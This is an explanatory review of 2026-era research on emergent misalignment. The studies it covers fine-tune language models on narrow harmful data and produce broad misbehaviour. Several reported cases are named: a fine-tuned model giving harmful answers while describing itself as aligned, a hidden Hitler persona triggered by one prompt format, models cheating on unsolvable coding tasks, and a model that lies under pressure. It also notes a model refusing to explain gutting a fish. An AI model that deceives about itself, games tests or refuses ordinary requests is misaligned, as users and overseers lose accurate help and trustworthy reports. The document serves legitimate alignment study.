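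The models' self-descriptions don't always match their behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was better described as an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned AI every time, although they gave many harmful answers. The insecure-code version recognised its harmful answers as its own only 14% of the time. If we explain these denials by saying that the model is playing a villain who lies, then its self-descriptions can't test whether it is playing a villain, because either answer would fit.

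Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it, provided the question also used the special format of the Hitler examples. In some models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also led them to give their name as Hitler. This is harder to explain if the models treated the instruction as evidence about who is speaking, because it should then have made that answer less likely. The models seem to have reacted partly to the words that the two instructions share. The effect varied widely between training runs, and a second instruction that the researchers tried was much less prone to it.

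Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. All four models also became much less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. They still did about as well on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

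Costa and Vicente then looked at the activations of one of the models, Qwen3, as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences between characters filled, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here each λ is the amount of variation along one principal component. The ratio is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged. At the last layer the ratio fell by 10.5%, which suggests that the characters had become less distinct from one another as well as shifted.

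The evidence for blurring is weaker than the word "collapse" implies. Averaged over all layers, the ratio fell only about half a percentage point further in the insecure-code model than in the secure-code one, and the researchers trained just one model of each kind. Consistency fell by 75% on their measure after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the loss was not specific to insecure code. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards darker characters and become worse at telling characters apart.

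## Whether good and bad share one direction, and what that would prove

When Betley and colleagues announced emergent misalignment in February 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, and that he would not have predicted it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) collects his posts. Yudkowsky took the result to mean that many kinds of good things, including secure code, had become tangled together in the model as a "central preference vector". If a model sorts everything by one measure of good and bad, training it to write bad code reverses that measure, and the model turns bad in other ways too.

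Yudkowsky found this hopeful because developers can only correct the behaviour they see. If a model's values are linked, correcting the visible behaviour also changes the rest. He thought this might let people get more useful work out of AI before it turned against them, but he did not expect it to last. He attributed the link to the crude way language models are organised, and expected a superintelligence to separate the values that today's models combine. He also saw a risk that breaking one rule, such as a ban on self-improvement, could make a model bad in general.

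Alex Turner of Google DeepMind called the same result bad news. Developers had been making helpful and harmless models fairly easily for years, so Turner already believed that good behaviour spreads. The new finding was that 6,000 examples of bad code could have effects nobody had intended or thought to look for. Turner also suspected that pretraining shapes a model's final values more than people had assumed, which would make mistakes harder to correct.

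Both men accepted that behaviours are linked inside the model, and they differed mainly in what they had expected. Another commenter, Karl Smith, suggested that the model might track whether it is serving the user rather than whether something is good, because training on insecure code did far less harm when the user had asked for such code.

### What a single concept predicts

If a model represents everything good or bad on one scale, and harmful fine-tuning moves it towards the bad end, then training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code should shift its activations in the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. Removing the direction found in one of the resulting models should also make the other behave better. Rewarding good conduct in one field should improve conduct in others, but a theory of learned characters predicts that too, so the match between directions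 is the more informative test.

Anna Soligo and colleagues ran that test in 2025. For each misaligned model, they took the difference between average activations to get a direction that could induce or reduce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had similarities above 0.8, but disputes how general the finding is.

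Soligo's group later asked why a model learns to be bad in general when it could learn to be bad only about, say, medicine. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's answer that the general solution is more efficient and more stable, and so easier for training to reach. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, and looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but became less misaligned in general. They found no meaningful example. They tested only one model and one dataset, so a narrower solution may still exist, but ordinary training doesn't seem to find it easily.

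*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) investigates whether the same model components produce the shared direction. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and studied their attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five with the largest effects in all three models.

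They then replaced the output of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table gives misalignment rates, including an average for random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
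| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, at least in the financial and sports models. But the rates come from only nine prompts, and all three models began as the same 3-billion-parameter model. The training sets are also alike in form, since each consists of questions from people seeking advice. Haseeb and Tahir did not include insecure code, where the case for a single direction is weakest.

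### Whether good training spreads

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested the prediction that training a model on some good traits improves its behavior more broadly. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which a grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit. Thirty of these gains were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

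In a stricter version, all the new conversations were about health. The resulting model still beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In OpenAI's blog post about the work, the researchers say this spread beyond health surprised them at first.

The researchers tested whether subject matter or refusals alone could explain the gains of the model trained on many subjects. When they kept its new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gains, so the reward mattered too. The model refused in 23.9% of its answers on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model. But when the researchers counted only the questions that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

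So good behaviour can spread from one field to others, much as bad behaviour does, but this doesn't show that a single concept is responsible. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that many of their tests may depend on honesty. If so, training honesty would raise the scores on all of those tests without affecting, for example, kindness.

Their comparison of existing OpenAI models also counts against a strong single axis. If one concept governed behaviour, a model that did well on one alignment test should do well on most of the others, but the average correlation between tests was only 0.107. The first principal component of the scores accounted for 28.2% of their variation, compared with the roughly 15% to 21% expected by chance. The tests have something in common, but most of what they measure is separate.

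### The distance account

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation of emergent misalignment: the effects of fine-tuning spread to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. To measure this similarity, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations to get a central point, **c**. The distance of a new prompt with activation **a** is 1 minus the cosine similarity of **a** and **c**. This distance is 0 when **a** and **c** point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

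They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be less evil the further the prompts were from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such trend.

This is good evidence that distance matters, but distance predicts any one answer less well than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer that gave the strongest result, though the pattern held across many layers. When they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the evil scores changed a lot, but distance from the training data predicted almost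 none of the change.

They challenge the idea of a single concept more directly by comparing misalignment directions, as Soligo's group did, but across datasets that differ in format.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
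| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The directions for medical advice and insecure code are essentially unrelated. Li and colleagues separately removed each direction from the activations of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same distinction between good and bad, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

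The idea of a single concept can still be defended. The last row of the table compares two versions of the same bad advice, and their similarity is only 0.46, so a direction found this way must include a good deal of information about format. The medical and insecure-code models could therefore share a concept that differences in format hide. The rise to 15.28% is harder to explain this way, but without a test that removes a random direction, it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to insecure code.

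Format changes behaviour as well as directions. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment rates fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem with re-alignment, where a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

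The "unpopular tastes" dataset, in the fourth row, trains the model to say it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos, which is odd but not immoral. Yet the resulting direction closely matches the one for dangerous medical advice. The two models seem to share something broader than morality, which may be closer to a representation of what most people approve of.

### The case against personas

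Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either instructed to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. The table shows the correlation between evil and distance from the insecure-code data.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
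|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

The average correlation for the evil instruction is close to zero (−0.08), mostly because the results for Olmo and Gemma cancel out. The instruction produced almost exactly the same correlation as fine-tuning did in Olmo, but a strong correlation in the opposite direction in Gemma.

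The comparison would be weak even if the numbers were consistent. The models that were told to be evil had never trained on insecure code, so there was no particular reason for their behaviour to depend on how similar a prompt was to such code. The results do count against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model adopt an evil character in every context. But the model could still adopt one more readily in contexts that resemble the training data, as the experiments with poisoned fish recipes suggest.

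*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona explanation by intervening on a subspace (a set of directions) that was present in the model before any harmful training. Keeping activations out of this subspace throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Distance may determine where the bad behaviour shows up, while persona directions determine its content.

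### Many values in one space

The evidence fits a third possibility better than it fits either one axis or none. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. They fine-tuned four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how each model's support for all 66 changed.

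They scored each change as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. If a model's support for a value rises from *a* to *a*′, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*). A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 1. A fall scores (*a*′ − *a*)/*a*, which is −1 if support falls to 0.

These effects could be predicted only partly before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures used activations from examples of the model upholding or violating each value. They reached 0.45, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The pattern of which values lie close together was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and fine-tuning methods. The correlation was about as high between models from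 different companies.

Two values that both line up with a third can oppose each other in a multidimensional space of values, but not on a single axis. For example, if three values are arrows on a sheet of paper, pointing at 0°, 60° and 120°, the middle arrow has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of the other two, which have a similarity of −0.5 with each other. Training on the first value should then promote the second, and training on the second should promote the third, but training on the first should work against the third.

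Training a model to have one virtue can weaken another. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate. They found four clusters among 266 values from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and called them attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. Warmth and accuracy plausibly belong to different clusters. They also trained models on sets of six values and found that when the directions for the values in a set were more alike, the model kept to those values better when the researchers inserted an answer that violated them.

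These experiments can't rule out a general axis of good and bad, because each test was a dilemma in which the model had to favour one value over another. Such a dilemma shows how the model ranks good things but would hide any concept they share. Each value's direction plausibly has a part shared with the others and a part of its own. The directions for moral foundations fit this account, since they were related but far from identical.

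### Two objections to the hopeful reading

Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. On the book's companion website, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls the finding a minor positive update and gives two reasons why it matters little for superintelligence.

One worry is that the direction probably doesn't point at real goodness. Many things correlate with goodness imperfectly, and a superintelligence that pushed hard along a direction tracking them would end up where they differ from goodness. The site suggests that the direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. Its example of poor judgment is a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to gut a fish, calling this unethical. The match between bad medical advice and unpopular tastes fits this worry rather well.

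The other objection rests on the old distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. The site's example is ChatGPT, which says that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages them. On this view, a model's good character is a mask, and what matters is whatever in the model selects the mask. Nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue a particular one of its own concepts.

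In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that gives this objection some support, though it is also encouraging. They found an honesty direction in a Llama model by comparing its truthful and evasive accounts of its own mistakes. They then used that direction to steer a version of the model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. This version's honesty score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, had dropped from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another. The first method also made this Llama model less capable on general tests, while the second largely avoided that.

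The honesty direction evidently remained usable after harmful training, which is useful for repairing or monitoring a model. But a model that still has the direction and lies anyway is what the objection describes. Even the original model scored only 56.3% without steering, so it was far from fully using what it represented. The extra honesty came from researchers changing the activations.

Optimists can answer that training also changes what a model does when nobody is steering it. After the health training at OpenAI, for example, the model cheated less at programming. The model trained on many subjects was also harder to corrupt with a prompt. When the researchers told it to give bad medical guidance, its average score on health evaluations fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. It also lost less general alignment when they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, but the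 comparison model in that test had no reinforcement learning at all, so the benefit may not come from the beneficial traits.

Optimists such as the economist Maxwell Tabarrok argue that linked behaviours make good conduct easier to enforce, since developers can train it in specific circumstances and expect it to carry over to others. A roughly right concept of goodness could then be enough for AI systems that help people work out the harder cases. Mowshowitz, who also leaned towards seeing the link as good news, thought the value of a generically good AI depended on whether people could use it to build one that is good in more exact ways. The experiments so far can't settle whether a model's direction for goodness points at real goodness, because none of them had a model search hard for whatever lies furthest along it.
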